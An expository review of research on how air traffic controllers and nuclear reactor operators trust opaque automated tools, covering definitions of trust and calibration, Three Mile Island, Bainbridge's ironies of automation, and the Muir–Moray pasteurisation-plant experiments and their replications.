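# Trust in black-box AI among air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators

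## What a black-box system is to a controller or a reactor operator

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft from colliding, and reactor operators run nuclear plants from a control room. Both are licensed experts, and both have worked with automation for decades. Some of the software that vendors and researchers now offer them proposes an action or identifies a fault without showing the steps behind it. Engineers call such a system a black box because the user sees the inputs and outputs but not the process that links them. (In aviation, "black box" also means a flight recorder.) People who study trust in these systems want to know when operators follow them, when they should, and why the two so often differ.

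### The two jobs

An en route controller directs aircraft through the long middle part of a flight, usually from a building far from any airport. In Britain, according to Procter and Rouncefield (2025) in *Trustworthy AI*, each controller is responsible for one sector, a block of airspace, and passes every aircraft to the next sector at a heading and level the two controllers have agreed beforehand. To keep aircraft safe, controllers must maintain the separation minimum, the smallest distance the rules allow between two aircraft. It varies with the airspace but is commonly 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either is enough, so two aircraft may cross at the same point on the map if they are at least 1,000 feet apart in height. A loss of separation occurs when they come closer than the minimum in both dimensions. Controllers also try to give few instructions and avoid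 delays.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, most new controllers in the United States train at the Federal Aviation Administration's academy and then typically spend more than 12 months training on the job. They must pass a performance exam twice a year throughout their careers.

Air traffic controllers' decisions have short deadlines. Flight International reported that a planning tool in European trials looked up to 20 minutes ahead, and that the short-term conflict alert, the last-resort alarm already in service, gave about 2 minutes' warning. *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* describes another tool that usually looks up to 8 minutes ahead and also checks the instructions a controller is about to give. A controller who acts on a prediction therefore has between about 2 and 20 minutes, while also handling all the other aircraft in the sector.

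The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators in the United States. Under the NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators*, a candidate must score at least 80% on 75 multiple-choice questions and pass an operating test, which includes a walk through the plant and a demonstration on its simulator. Senior reactor operators, who supervise the others, answer 25 more questions. The licence lasts six years and is valid only for the plant named in the application. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing*, operators also repeat their training every 24 months and take an operating test every year.

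*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says automatic systems should handle fast faults so that nobody in the control room needs to act for about 30 minutes. ONR's reason is that power reactors are complex and their faults can be hard to diagnose. The guidance also quotes an International Atomic Energy Agency rule that designers must assess how an operator could make matters worse through a wrong diagnosis, as the crew at Three Mile Island did in 1979. The half hour is a design rule for protection against accidents, though, and an operator trying to correct a smaller disturbance before the protection system shuts the reactor down (a "trip") may have less time.

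### Trust, credibility and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the research, gives the definition of trust that fits operators best. It defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a system or another person will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is what the person then does, such as following the system's output or leaving the task to it.

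Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the act of doing so. Lee and See object that such definitions mix up trust with everything else that shapes behaviour, including workload and operators' confidence in their own skill. For example, a controller with a full sector may trust a tool but never have time to open it, while a colleague who doubts the tool may follow its advice because she has no time to work out her own solution. An experimenter who only counted accepted advisories (actions that a system proposes and the operator may accept or reject) would wrongly conclude that the colleague trusted the tool more.

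A system's trustworthiness is how much it deserves trust, regardless of how much a person trusts it. Researchers call a person's trust calibrated when it is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Poorly calibrated trust can lead to overreliance, which means following the system when it is wrong, or underreliance, which means rejecting it when it is right.

A controller's overall trust in a tool can match its average accuracy and still be wrong in each situation. Suppose a conflict tool gives correct warnings in 95 of 100 cases when both aircraft fly level, and in 60 of 100 when one of them is climbing. If the two situations are equally common, the tool is right 77.5% of the time. A controller who always trusts it at that level will trust it too little in level flight and too much in climbs. Such trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which means that trust attaches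 to a particular function of the system, or to the system in particular circumstances. They treat resolution separately, as whether a large change in what the system can do produces a similarly large change in trust.

Credibility is narrower than trust. Rieh and Danielson, in *Credibility* (2007), treat it as believability, a quality that people perceive in a source and that may or may not lead them to act. They draw on Tseng and Fogg's earlier argument that phrases such as "trust the information" or "believe the output" refer to credibility, while trust concerns dependability. A controller may find one climb proposed by a tool believable and still refuse to let the tool manage the sector.

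People may also find a system credible for reasons that have little to do with whether it works. Rieh and Danielson report that Fogg's sources of credibility include general assumptions, what third parties say, how something looks on simple inspection, and first-hand experience. An operator can draw on all of these except experience on the first day with a new tool.

Lee and See divide the information behind trust in automation into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The operator of a black-box system has its track record and its designers' stated intent, but doesn't know how it works. Lee and See argue that trust tends to be more fragile when it is based on only one of these kinds of information than when it is based on several. Their evidence comes largely from studies of trust between people, so it is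 plausible but not yet established that the same is true of trust in machines.

### Where opacity comes from

Operators lose sight of a system's workings for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Sometimes a system is opaque simply because its logic is too long to follow. Each rule in a large program may be plain, but nobody could trace them all while an alarm sounds. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which is about regulators, not control rooms, describes the same difficulty on another scale. Officials could review any one of more than 1,250 authorised medical AI devices, but reviewing all of them is a strain. An operator would understand complex logic better with more time and training.

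A model learned from data is harder to understand. A training program adjusts a neural network's many numerical weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. The developers do not write down rules, and the finished model contains no list of reasons for anyone to read. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) describes the result as opaque to programmers as well as users, so extra time with the manual will not help a controller or reactor operator understand it much better.

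Other systems do not display their process to the user, although their designers understand them perfectly well. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management, describes a conflict tool that shades out certain flights according to preset criteria. This frees the controller's attention for the flights that matter, but a controller who does not know the criteria cannot say why a given aircraft has been shaded out. A better display or an hour of instruction would fix this.

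Vendors may also keep a design secret. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls this proprietary opacity and treats it as the simplest form because the owner chose to conceal the design and could disclose it. Redesigning the screen will not help if the manufacturer withholds the information it should display.

One product can have all of these problems at once. Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the system. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a philosophical paper that takes its examples from the military, points out that a system may be understandable in principle but opaque in practice to users who lack the means to question it. For example, the engineer who wrote a conflict tool may understand it far better than the controller who uses it.

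A tool can be a black box to a controller without using AI. One possible example is medium-term conflict detection, the kind of planning tool that European controllers tried in the trials above. AIN's *Eurocontrol upbeat over conflict-resolution tool* (2007) explains the method. The program calculates each aircraft's path from its flight plan, its performance figures and the weather, corrects the path as the flight proceeds, puts a buffer zone around it, and notifies the controller of any pair whose paths conflict. An engineer could reproduce every step of this arithmetic. But if the screen shows only the flagged pair, the controller cannot tell whether the warning stems from a real convergence, a poor wind forecast or a generous buffer.

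Accidents with conventional automation illustrate the same point. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in.

When a machine-learning model gives an operator a puzzling output, there may be nobody who can explain it, whereas an engineer can usually trace a conventional tool's output back to its cause, even if only the next morning.

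### Two aircraft and an instruction without a reason

Suppose two aircraft, A and B, are both at 34,000 feet. The controller's tool predicts that they will pass 3 nautical miles apart in six minutes, less than the required 5. It displays the advisory "climb A by 1,000 feet" without giving a reason.

The controller can check much of this. The radar display shows that A and B share a level and that their tracks converge. A climb of 1,000 feet would restore the vertical minimum, so the proposed action is the right size. Checking whether it will take effect in time requires some geometry, because the aircraft breach the 5-mile minimum before they reach their closest point, where they will be 3 miles apart. By Pythagoras, they cover √(5² − 3²) = 4 miles of relative movement between the breach and that point. If their relative speed is 600 knots, or 10 miles a minute, those 4 miles take 24 seconds,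 and the controller has 5 minutes and 36 seconds before the breach. If A is slowly overtaking B on a nearly parallel track, with a relative speed of only 60 knots, the same 4 miles take four minutes, and they lose separation two minutes from now. A climb at 1,000 feet per minute takes one minute, plus the time for the radio call and the pilot's response. That leaves ample time in the first case but little in the second. Experienced controllers judge this by eye, and all the information they need is in front of them.

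They can also look for other traffic at 35,000 feet. Neighbouring levels usually carry traffic in opposite directions, so the climb would put A among aircraft coming the other way.

If a third aircraft, C, is descending towards 35,000 feet, the display cannot show whether the tool's calculation included it. The controller spots C, rejects the climb and safely turns A instead, but she still does not know why the tool proposed the climb. According to Flight International, the conflict tool in the European trials used the latest clearances (instructions to pilots) that controllers had entered into the system. If her tool works the same way, the error may have been a one-off that occurred because nobody had yet entered C's descent. Or the tool may always handle descending aircraft badly and will fail again in the same way, and she cannot tell from the screen which explanation is right.

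If C is absent, the climb is safe and the controller accepts it, but she still learns nothing about what the tool would have proposed with C in the way.

Checking an output settles one case, while understanding the system lets the operator predict cases that have not come up yet, especially those in which it will fail. Many successful checks give a controller a rough idea of how often the tool fails, but not of when it will fail. After 100 correct advisories in a row, the true failure rate could still be nearly 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and that limit only holds for traffic like the traffic in those 100 cases.

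### A fault that nobody can see

The reactor operator is in a worse position, because even the single check is indirect. In many plants, hot radioactive water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water on the other side. If one tube leaks and a diagnostic tool reports it, the operator cannot look at the tube to confirm. The operator can see only the effects of the leak, which are rising radiation on the steam side, a falling water level in the reactor circuit, and pumps working harder to make up the loss. Some of these signs would also appear if the leak were somewhere else, and a faulty sensor can produce any one of them alone.

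Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, describe information an operator could use to test such a diagnosis. Each abnormal operating procedure, the written instructions for a particular kind of disturbance, has entry conditions that the operator can compare with current readings. Signal validation shows whether an instrument is faulty. Trends show whether the plant is developing as expected for the named fault. The time left before a trip shows how long the operator can keep investigating. Cho and Lee include these checks in a proposed screen, which they have not yet tested with operators.

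These checks test only whether the diagnosis is consistent with the evidence, and a different fault may be consistent with it too. The operator's next step is to choose a procedure, and the wrong one treats a fault the plant does not have. The controller, by contrast, needs to know whether two aircraft will stay apart, and the radar shows that within minutes.

Cho and Lee note that diagnostic models may behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training data, are sensitive to faulty instrument signals, and can lose accuracy when trained on simulator data that differ from the real plant's. Sensitivity to faulty signals creates a further difficulty because the operator reads the same instruments as the model. A failed sensor can mislead both at once, and their agreement will look like confirmation unless an independent measurement exposes the mistake.

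### What opacity costs the operator

The most immediate problem is the time spent checking. An advisory saves work only if verifying it takes less effort than solving the problem from scratch. This is probably true for the two aircraft, but an operator given a reactor diagnosis may have to either repeat most of the reasoning the tool was supposed to do or accept the answer without checking it.

Being able to foresee failures matters more, because operators constantly rely on it. Procter and Rouncefield watched controllers at work in two British operations rooms and talked with 12 of them. The conflict tools there were not fully dependable, but the work was still safe. Procter and Rouncefield think this was because controllers had learned the tools' weak spots and told colleagues about them. "We just know about its weakness," one controller said of a tool they rated as right about 90% of the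 time. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that AI tools need not be perfect to be useful, provided that controllers can learn their limits in the same way.

That proviso is important. The study relied on fieldwork and interviews, and did not measure how well the controllers' sense of a tool's weaknesses matched its actual errors. People can also learn a tool's weaknesses only if those weaknesses stay the same long enough to be found. If a vendor retrains a model, its errors may change, possibly with no indication on the screen.

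Taking over is hard for a related reason. An operator who rejects an output, or whose tool stops working, needs to know what state things are in. Suppose a controller has accepted several advisories from one plan and the tool fails halfway through. She now has aircraft on headings that make sense only together with instructions nobody has given yet. She can see where each aircraft is going, but she has to reconstruct the plan, in less time than she would have had to make it herself.

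The operator also remains answerable for the decision, however the law eventually settles liability. A controller who accepts the tool's recommended climb gives the pilot the instruction herself. If an investigator later asks why she climbed aircraft A instead of turning aircraft B, she can describe the checks she made but not the tool's reasons, which she never saw.

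## 1979 to 1999: Why research on trust began with plant operators

The people who first wrote about trust in automation were worried about experts such as pilots, reactor crews and process operators, who run chemical works, paper mills and similar plants. But a good deal of the early evidence came from people who were not experts. In one of the experiments that later researchers cite most often, the "operators" were six engineering students running a simulated dairy. The common account that research on trust dealt with experts and research on credibility with the general public is therefore only half right.

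### Two kinds of research

Research on credibility is much older than research on trust in machines. Rieh and Danielson trace it to Aristotle, who considered how a speaker's character helps persuade an audience. Systematic work began in the early 1950s, when Carl Hovland and his colleagues examined how a source's characteristics affect whether people accept its message. Communication researchers then spent decades comparing the credibility of newspapers, radio, television and eventually the internet. In their best-known survey question, they asked which of four news media people would be most inclined to believe if the four reported the same story differently. Meanwhile, information scientists studied how people judge documents and, later, web pages.

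Rieh and Danielson object that the survey question shows which medium people believe but not why. The situation it describes is also easier than a reactor operator's. Someone who reads two conflicting news reports can believe neither, but an operator with two conflicting instruments has to decide what to do about the plant, even if the decision is to do nothing.

The two fields were never fully separate. Rieh and Danielson's review also covers management information systems and health science, whose users include professionals, and the first theory of trust in machines drew on research about couples. But the fields did differ in emphasis. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, point out that automation was historically used by highly trained people in settings such as flight and process control. Consumers got it later, in cameras that recognise a scene and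 cars that help with parking.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor, in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor circuit rose, and a relief valve opened, as designed, to let off steam. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. When the pressure had fallen far enough, the control system cut the power that held the valve open. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours.

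A light on the control panel was the crew's most direct indication of whether the valve was open. The light was wired to the valve's power supply rather than to a sensor on the valve, so it came on when the control system ordered the valve to open and went out when that order ended. When it went out, the crew knew that the valve had received the command to close, and they inferred that it had closed. But the light would also go out if the valve failed to close, which was when the crew most needed to know its position.

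The crew had other evidence. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the valve had already been leaking before the accident, so the heat did not seem to indicate a new problem. Falling pressure pointed to a leak. But the water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates pressure, and the operators had been trained to worry about overfilling it. So they cut back the emergency water that the plant had automatically started injecting. The core overheated, and about half of it melted. John Kemeny's presidential commission on the accident found that more than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes.

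The accident shows that a licensed crew can rely on an indicator without knowing what it measures. An engineer could have explained the circuit in a sentence, and a sensor on the valve would have removed the problem. The accident is not clear evidence of misplaced trust, because nobody measured the crew's trust and other readings also misled them.

After the accident, US regulators required reviews of control-room design and a computer display of the most important safety readings. In *Human-System Interface Design*, a chapter written in the late 1980s, a National Academies panel on human factors in nuclear safety expected much more computing, including decision aids based on artificial intelligence. The panel also admitted that there was "little understanding, at present" of what makes a person trust or distrust a machine, its advice or its actions.

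### The operator as supervisor

By then the engineer Thomas Sheridan and others called the operator's new job supervisory control. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) quotes Sheridan and Hennessy's 1984 definition, in which the supervisor starts, monitors and adjusts a process that otherwise runs under automatic control. For example, a supervisor sets the temperature to 80 degrees, lets the controller move the valve, and watches in case they need to step in, whereas an operator working by hand turns the valve whenever the temperature drifts.

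To decide whether to step in, an operator has to predict what an automatic controller will do next. Lee and See credit Sheridan with the idea that trust might affect how people deal with automation much as it affects how they deal with each other. People rely on trust instead of supervision when nobody can observe everything directly, which is roughly the position of one operator watching dozens of automatic controllers.

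The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what was wrong with this job in a short 1983 paper, "Ironies of automation". She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people slow and unreliable, but leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These usually include taking over when the automation fails. Manual skill fades without practice, so an operator who was an expert before the process was automated may be out of practice when that happens. The operator also needs more skill than usual at that point, because the plant is behaving abnormally.

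The operator is also supposed to notice the failure. According to laboratory research that Bainbridge cited, even a motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, which keeps the readings normal until the controller reaches its limit. An operator who notices the fault in time still needs to know the state of the plant. Bainbridge observed that process operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency does not allow time for this.

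One of her points applies directly to black-box systems. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, using more information and in less time, the operator cannot check those decisions as they are made and can judge only whether they look acceptable. A system can therefore be opaque in practice simply because it works faster than its operator.

She argues from earlier research, mostly with industrial operators, and her paper contains no new experiment and no theory of trust. The National Academies panel, however, cited cases that fit her argument. In one, productivity fell after a move from manual to supervisory control in the steel industry because the operators had too little support in their new role. The panel suggested that designers keep the operator continuously active even in a highly automated plant, which would preserve skill and awareness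 but give up some of the labour savings from automation.

### Operators who doubted the screen

Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, provided field evidence from working operators. It described pulp and paper mills that were moving their operators from the mill floor into computerised control rooms. Experienced workers had judged the process by feeling the pulp, smelling the chemicals and listening to the machinery. In the control room they had numbers on a screen. Some doubted that the numbers corresponded to anything real, and would walk out to the equipment to check.

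Lee and See note that some of the mill operators rejected the automatic controllers altogether, and the mills lost part of the benefit. This is underreliance if the controllers worked well, but it is harder to call it irrational, because the operators had years of evidence that their own senses were reliable and almost none about the screen. The new arrangement had also taken away their usual way of checking it. Zuboff thought that trust in such technology came from trial and error, from understanding it, and partly from a leap of faith.

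Nuclear plants had similar troubles. The National Academies panel describes mechanical counters that clicked whenever an automatic system moved a device. Nobody had designed the clicks as a signal, but operators used their rate to follow what the automatic controller was doing. The panel also reports that some control rooms replaced their wall of alarm tiles in fixed positions with a chronological list on a computer. The list contained the same data, but operators had been reading the pattern of lit tiles, and at least one plant had to go back to the tiles.

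These cases all come from working operators, which is an advantage over the experiments that followed, but several things changed at once. A mill worker who switched off a controller may have distrusted it, but she may also have feared for her job or preferred the old way of working. Observation alone could not easily separate these motives, and nobody had yet asked operators to rate their trust numerically.

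### Which explanations hold up

High stakes explain part of the interest in plant operators, since an accident can destroy a reactor within hours. But stakes matter to research on trust in automation only when a machine does some of the work. Surgeons also do dangerous work, yet their trust in automation attracted little research in the 1980s because they used so little of it.

Operators also could not work without machines, because nobody can look inside a running reactor. This dependence makes a misleading instrument dangerous, but it is a poor reason for studying trust, since an operator with no alternative will use the machine whether or not she trusts it. Trust can change what people do only if they have a choice, so the researchers who later built the simulated dairy let participants run it by hand.

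Supervisory control is the best explanation because it creates that choice and makes it central to the job. It also helps explain why researchers paid less attention to other computers. By the 1980s people used cash machines and automatic lifts, which had real control over their money and movements. But a customer at a cash machine does not supervise it and cannot take over when it fails.

Lee and See argue that trust matters less in stable organisations that run on procedures, and few workplaces rely on procedures more than a nuclear plant. If they are right, trust should make little difference to a reactor operator on an ordinary day but a great deal during events the procedures don't cover. Such events are rare and hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

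Research on trust began with plant operators partly because the researchers knew process control. Neville Moray, a psychologist who chaired the National Academies panel, worked on the first trust experiments with two younger researchers, Bonnie Muir and John Lee. This early work hardly involved air traffic controllers. Computers displayed their flights and warned of conflicts, but controllers still worked out the instructions themselves.

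### Muir's theory

Muir published her theory in 1987 and set it out more fully in 1994. She built it from two accounts of trust between people, which Jieun Lee summarises. The sociologist Bernard Barber had divided trust into three expectations: that the natural and social order will persist, that people will be technically competent in their roles, and that those with obligations to us will put our interests before their own. A patient, for instance, expects a surgeon to operate well and to recommend only operations the patient needs.

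The other account came from John Rempel and his colleagues, who studied close relationships. In their view, trust depends first on predictability, the consistency of the partner's behaviour. It then shifts to dependability, a judgement about what sort of person the partner is, and finally to faith, confidence about situations the couple have never been in. Muir crossed the two schemes and applied the result to machines. Someone using a new controller would first notice whether its actions were consistent, then come to regard the whole machine as dependable, and finally believe that it would work in conditions it had not yet encountered.

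The scheme may not fit a machine, because a pump has no motives and so cannot put the operator's interests before its own. Muir dealt with this in the questionnaire by asking whether the pump did the job its designers had given it and kept the right volume of milk in the system. That is a sensible question, but the answers are bound to resemble those to the competence question, which was whether the pump performed its function properly.

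Muir's early paper was also one of the first to discuss calibrating trust in machines. If trust could be too high as well as too low, designers could not assume that more trust was better.

*The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) later compared trust in people and machines directly. Participants shared a simulated process with either automation or a stand-in for a human partner. Trust had a similar effect on how they divided the work in both cases, though it was weaker with the human partner. With the human partner, but not with automation, their decisions also depended on how trustworthy they thought they seemed to the partner. So Muir's borrowing was reasonable, but not every part of trust between people applies to automation.

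### Six students and a milk plant

Muir and Moray tested the theory on a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant and published the results in 1996. Jieun Lee, who later rebuilt the program, describes how it worked. Raw milk flowed into a vat, and a pump sent it on to a heater. Milk that left the heater at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius was pasteurised and counted towards the score. Cooler milk recirculated, and hotter milk was burnt and wasted. Participants could type in a pump rate or switch to an automatic mode that matched the pump rate to the incoming flow.

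Six male engineering students took part. They trained for at least seven sessions, until they averaged 80%, and could earn a bonus. They then ran nine versions of the plant, which combined three pump conditions with three display conditions. The pump delivered exactly the rate requested, missed it by a constant amount, or missed it by an amount that varied. The display of the pump rate was accurate, wrong by a constant amount, or wrong by an amount that varied.

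This design was clever because a faulty pump and a faulty display can produce the same reading. If an operator requests 20 litres per second and the display reads 22, the pump may be delivering 22, which is 10% too much, or it may be delivering 20 while the display reads 10% too high. (The 10% comes from Jieun Lee's version of the program.) To tell the faults apart, the operator has to look at the vat. If milk flows in at 20 litres per second and none comes back from the heater, the amount in the vat stays the same when only the display is wrong and falls by 2 litres per second when the pump is. The crew at Three Mile Island had to make the same kind of inference, with much less time to practise.

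After each run, participants marked ratings on 100-millimetre lines that ran from "not at all" to "extremely high". They rated how far they trusted the pump, whether they could predict its behaviour from moment to moment (predictability), whether they could count on it to do its job (dependability) and whether it would cope with other conditions in future (faith).

Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and that any sign of incompetence reduced it. Participants rated an accurate pump highest, one with a constant error lower and one with a variable error lowest, and the same order held for the display. Trust also grew over repeated runs with a constant error, but not with a variable one. This makes sense, because an operator who always gets 10% too much can learn to ask for about 18 litres when she wants 20, but she can't correct in advance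 for an error that changes each time.

Participants used the automation when they trusted it and worked by hand when they didn't. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Monitoring less saves effort while the automation is working, but operators then take longer to notice when it fails, which is what Bainbridge had worried about.

The experiment contradicted one part of the theory. Muir had expected predictability to matter first and faith last, but faith was the best predictor of trust at the beginning, then dependability, and predictability at the end. A plausible explanation is that a beginner has not yet seen enough of the machine's behaviour to judge whether it is consistent, and has to go by what machines are generally like.

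### How trust carries over from one trial to the next

John Lee used the same kind of plant for his doctoral research, in which he and Moray wanted to know how trust changes over time. In their paper of 1992, Lee and Moray introduced faults into the pasteurisation plant and fitted what they called a trust transfer function. In simplified notation it has this form:

T(t) = φ·T(t−1) + a₁·P(t) + a₂·P(t−1) + b₁·F(t) + b₂·F(t−1) + e(t)

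T(t) is the operator's trust after trial t, P is how well the plant performed, F is the size of the fault, and e is the variation the other terms don't explain. The number φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of trust that carries over from the previous trial. Good performance raises trust, and a fault lowers it.

The carried-over trust is the important part because it makes the effect of a fault outlast the fault. Suppose φ is 0.6 and a single fault lowers trust by 20 points on a 100-point scale (both numbers are invented for the example). If nothing else changes, trust is still down 12 points after one more trial, 7 after two and 4 after three, although the pump worked perfectly in all three. During those trials the operator trusts the pump less than its performance warrants. If the fault persists, the total loss grows from 20 points to 32, then 39, and approaches 50.

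Trust behaved roughly like this after a fault. John Lee (1992) reports in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that the effects of both brief and continuing faults spread over several trials. According to Jieun Lee's account of the experiment, trust began to recover while a continuing fault was still present, though not to its earlier level. The equation can account for this because operators learn to work around a fault, which improves the plant's performance and so raises trust.

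P measures the whole plant, including the operator's contribution. An operator who compensates well for a bad pump, as experts are most likely to do, gets good results and may come to trust the pump more than it deserves.

### Trust against self-confidence

Trust alone did not explain when participants switched to automatic control. Lee and Moray proposed that people compare their trust in the automatic controller with their confidence in their own ability to do the job by hand, and tend to use automation when their trust is greater. An operator who rates her trust at 70 and her self-confidence at 85 would therefore tend to work by hand, even though she trusts the machine quite well. Another who rates them at 40 and 20 would tend to leave the job to an automatic controller he considers poor.

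John Lee tested this in four experiments with the pasteurisation plant, the first of which dealt with the faults described above. In the second, participants had three automatic controllers and rated their trust and self-confidence after each trial. A time-series model of the two ratings, combined with each person's bias for or against automatic control, accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the controllers. The third experiment gave similar results with different faults, and the biases matched people's general attitudes towards automation. In the fourth, participants more often checked the controllers they distrusted, in line with Muir and Moray's findings.

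These percentages are high for research on behaviour, but they describe the whole model, so they do not separate the effect of trust from a participant's preference for working by hand and tendency to continue doing so. The ratings and choices also came from the same people in the same session, so causation may run both ways. Deciding to work by hand may lead someone to rate her self-confidence higher.

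The comparison is still the most useful result of this early work because it separates two causes of underreliance that need different remedies. Evidence of a good tool's record may help when an operator rejects it because she thinks it is bad. But if she thinks the tool is good and believes she is better, that evidence will not change anything unless she also sees her own record.

### When other students ran the same plant

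Jieun Lee repeated Muir and Moray's experiment in Japan about three decades later, first with 12 male students and then with 12 engineering students, half of them women. She excluded from the analysis participants who crashed the plant by letting the vat run empty. Her results differ from the original ones more than one would like for such an influential experiment.

| | Muir and Moray | Lee, first replication | Lee, second replication |
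|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 male engineering students | 12 male students (9 analysed) | 12 engineering students (10 analysed) |
| Time in automatic pump mode | 11.7% | 63.9% | 26.9% |
| Correlation between trust and automatic mode | High | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Best predictor of trust | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, except after the last training session (faith) |

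The replications did not reproduce the order of faith, dependability and predictability. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) report a further attempt, but it is not independent confirmation, because Jieun Lee is one of the team and her thesis draws on the same work. Her preferred explanation is that automation was unfamiliar in the 1980s and is now everywhere. That may be right, but the replications also differed from the original study in country, language and possibly the plant's settings.

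The questions may explain this result. Asking people whether they can count on the pump to do its job is almost the same as asking whether they trust it, so we would expect dependability to predict trust. The ratings were also closely correlated with each other, and at each stage only six, nine or ten people gave ratings, once each. With so few people, one unusual participant can change which rating best predicts trust.

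The weaker link between trust and use is more troubling, because so much later work assumes that the two are linked. A correlation of 0.31 means that trust accounted for about 10% of the variation in the use of automatic mode. In the second replication, the link was too small to distinguish from chance. Habit may explain some of this, since three participants in the first replication worked only by hand and three only in automatic mode. The evidence for the rule about self-confidence was a little stronger. Participants used automatic mode 31% of the time and made about 19 manual adjustments when they rated their trust above their self-confidence, compared with 25% of the time and 45 adjustments when their self-confidence was higher. Jieun Lee warns that this pattern may reflect differences between individuals.

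A variable error in the display lowered trust in both replications. Because this result recurred, FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, is a little too simple in recording the first replication as a failure. In that replication, average trust was 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a variably wrong one. Faults in the pump itself had no reliable effect on overall trust, although a constant fault in the pump did lower the score. Trust followed what the students could see on the screen more closely than it followed how well the pump worked. Most participants in the first replication noticed that something was wrong but could not say whether the pump or the display was at fault.

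### From students to licensed operators

These experiments could not have tested expert operators of the plant, because it existed only as a program. John Lee's participants, whatever their background, also first encountered the plant in the laboratory. In these papers, "operators" are people who operated the simulation.

Some of the findings probably still apply to real control rooms. Licensed operators, too, probably lose trust in a machine after it fails, and probably watch a controller they distrust at least as closely as one they trust. But experience may affect how quickly trust recovers, how large a fault has to be before operators care, and which quality of the machine matters most.

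A licensed operator's self-confidence rests on years of work, examinations and events that went well or badly, while a student's confidence in running the dairy rested on a few training sessions and could change within an afternoon. If people weigh trust against self-confidence, an expert should be slow to hand over to automation a task she has mastered. She might too readily hand over a task she has never been able to do by hand, such as tracking hundreds of readings at once. The pasteurisation experiments suggest both predictions but did not test them with experts.

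The students could also choose between manual and automatic control whenever they liked, whereas plant procedures often specify which to use. A student who chose badly lost only some milk and perhaps a bonus. The National Academies panel had recommended simulator experiments that were closer to the real job, with operators who had practised with a new system for at least 50 to 100 hours. It also wanted researchers to include unknown faults and combinations of small failures.

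Jieun Lee calls for experiments with expert operators and mentions one result that suggests they may differ from students. Nora Balfe and her colleagues studied professional rail operators in 2018 and found that predictability was an important part of their trust in an automated control system. Lee suggests that the students knew nothing bad could happen, while people who run a real railway cannot ignore even minor errors. The two studies used different machines and methods, so it is still only a hypothesis that expertise explains the difference.

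## 1999 to 2026: How expertise changes trust in a machine

Balfe's rail operators may have judged their system by different standards than the students did because they knew the work. *Credibility and Computing Technology* (Tseng and Fogg, 1999) had similarly argued, from the few studies then available, that people who know a subject judge a computer product more strictly and tend to find it less credible, especially after it makes a mistake. Its example is an experienced surgeon using a surgical simulator. People who do not know the subject, or who have already failed at the task on their own, are more likely to believe the computer.

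### The gullibility error and the incredulity error

Novices may believe an unreliable system, which Tseng and Fogg call the gullibility error. Experts may reject a system that would have helped them, which they call the incredulity error. Both errors are misjudgements, and they usually but not always lead to overreliance and underreliance, respectively. A reactor operator who wrongly thinks a diagnostic tool is useless commits the incredulity error even when plant procedures require her to follow it.

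In 1999, schools and other institutions were already teaching people to avoid gullibility, for example by checking the accuracy and source of information. Tseng and Fogg knew of no outside group working on the opposite error, incredulity, so they left that to the people who design and distribute computer products. Those people benefit from being believed, which is a reason to be careful when a vendor complains that experts are too sceptical.

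An expert who rejects a system makes an error only if the system would have improved her decisions, which depends on how good it is compared with her. Tseng and Fogg did not work out that comparison.

### Whether it helps to know how a system works

Tseng and Fogg looked at studies of whether people find a computer more credible when they understand how it reaches its conclusions, and the studies disagreed. Bauhs and Cooke had reported in 1994 that people who knew more about a system found it less credible, while other researchers had found the opposite. Tseng and Fogg called for more research.

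Lee and See describe three bases of trust: performance, process and purpose. This distinction may explain why the results conflict. Someone who learns how a system works learns about its process, and the effect on trust should depend on what she learns. A controller has good reason to trust a conflict tool less in climbs if she discovers that it assumes the same climb rate for every aircraft, and more if she discovers that it uses each aircraft's own performance figures.

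People also infer one basis for trust from another. An operator who sees good results may assume the method behind them is sound, and one who knows what a tool is for may guess how it works. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when these inferences conflict with each other or with what the operator observes. With a black box, the operator can only guess how it works, so a few good results may lead the operator to trust it more than those results justify.

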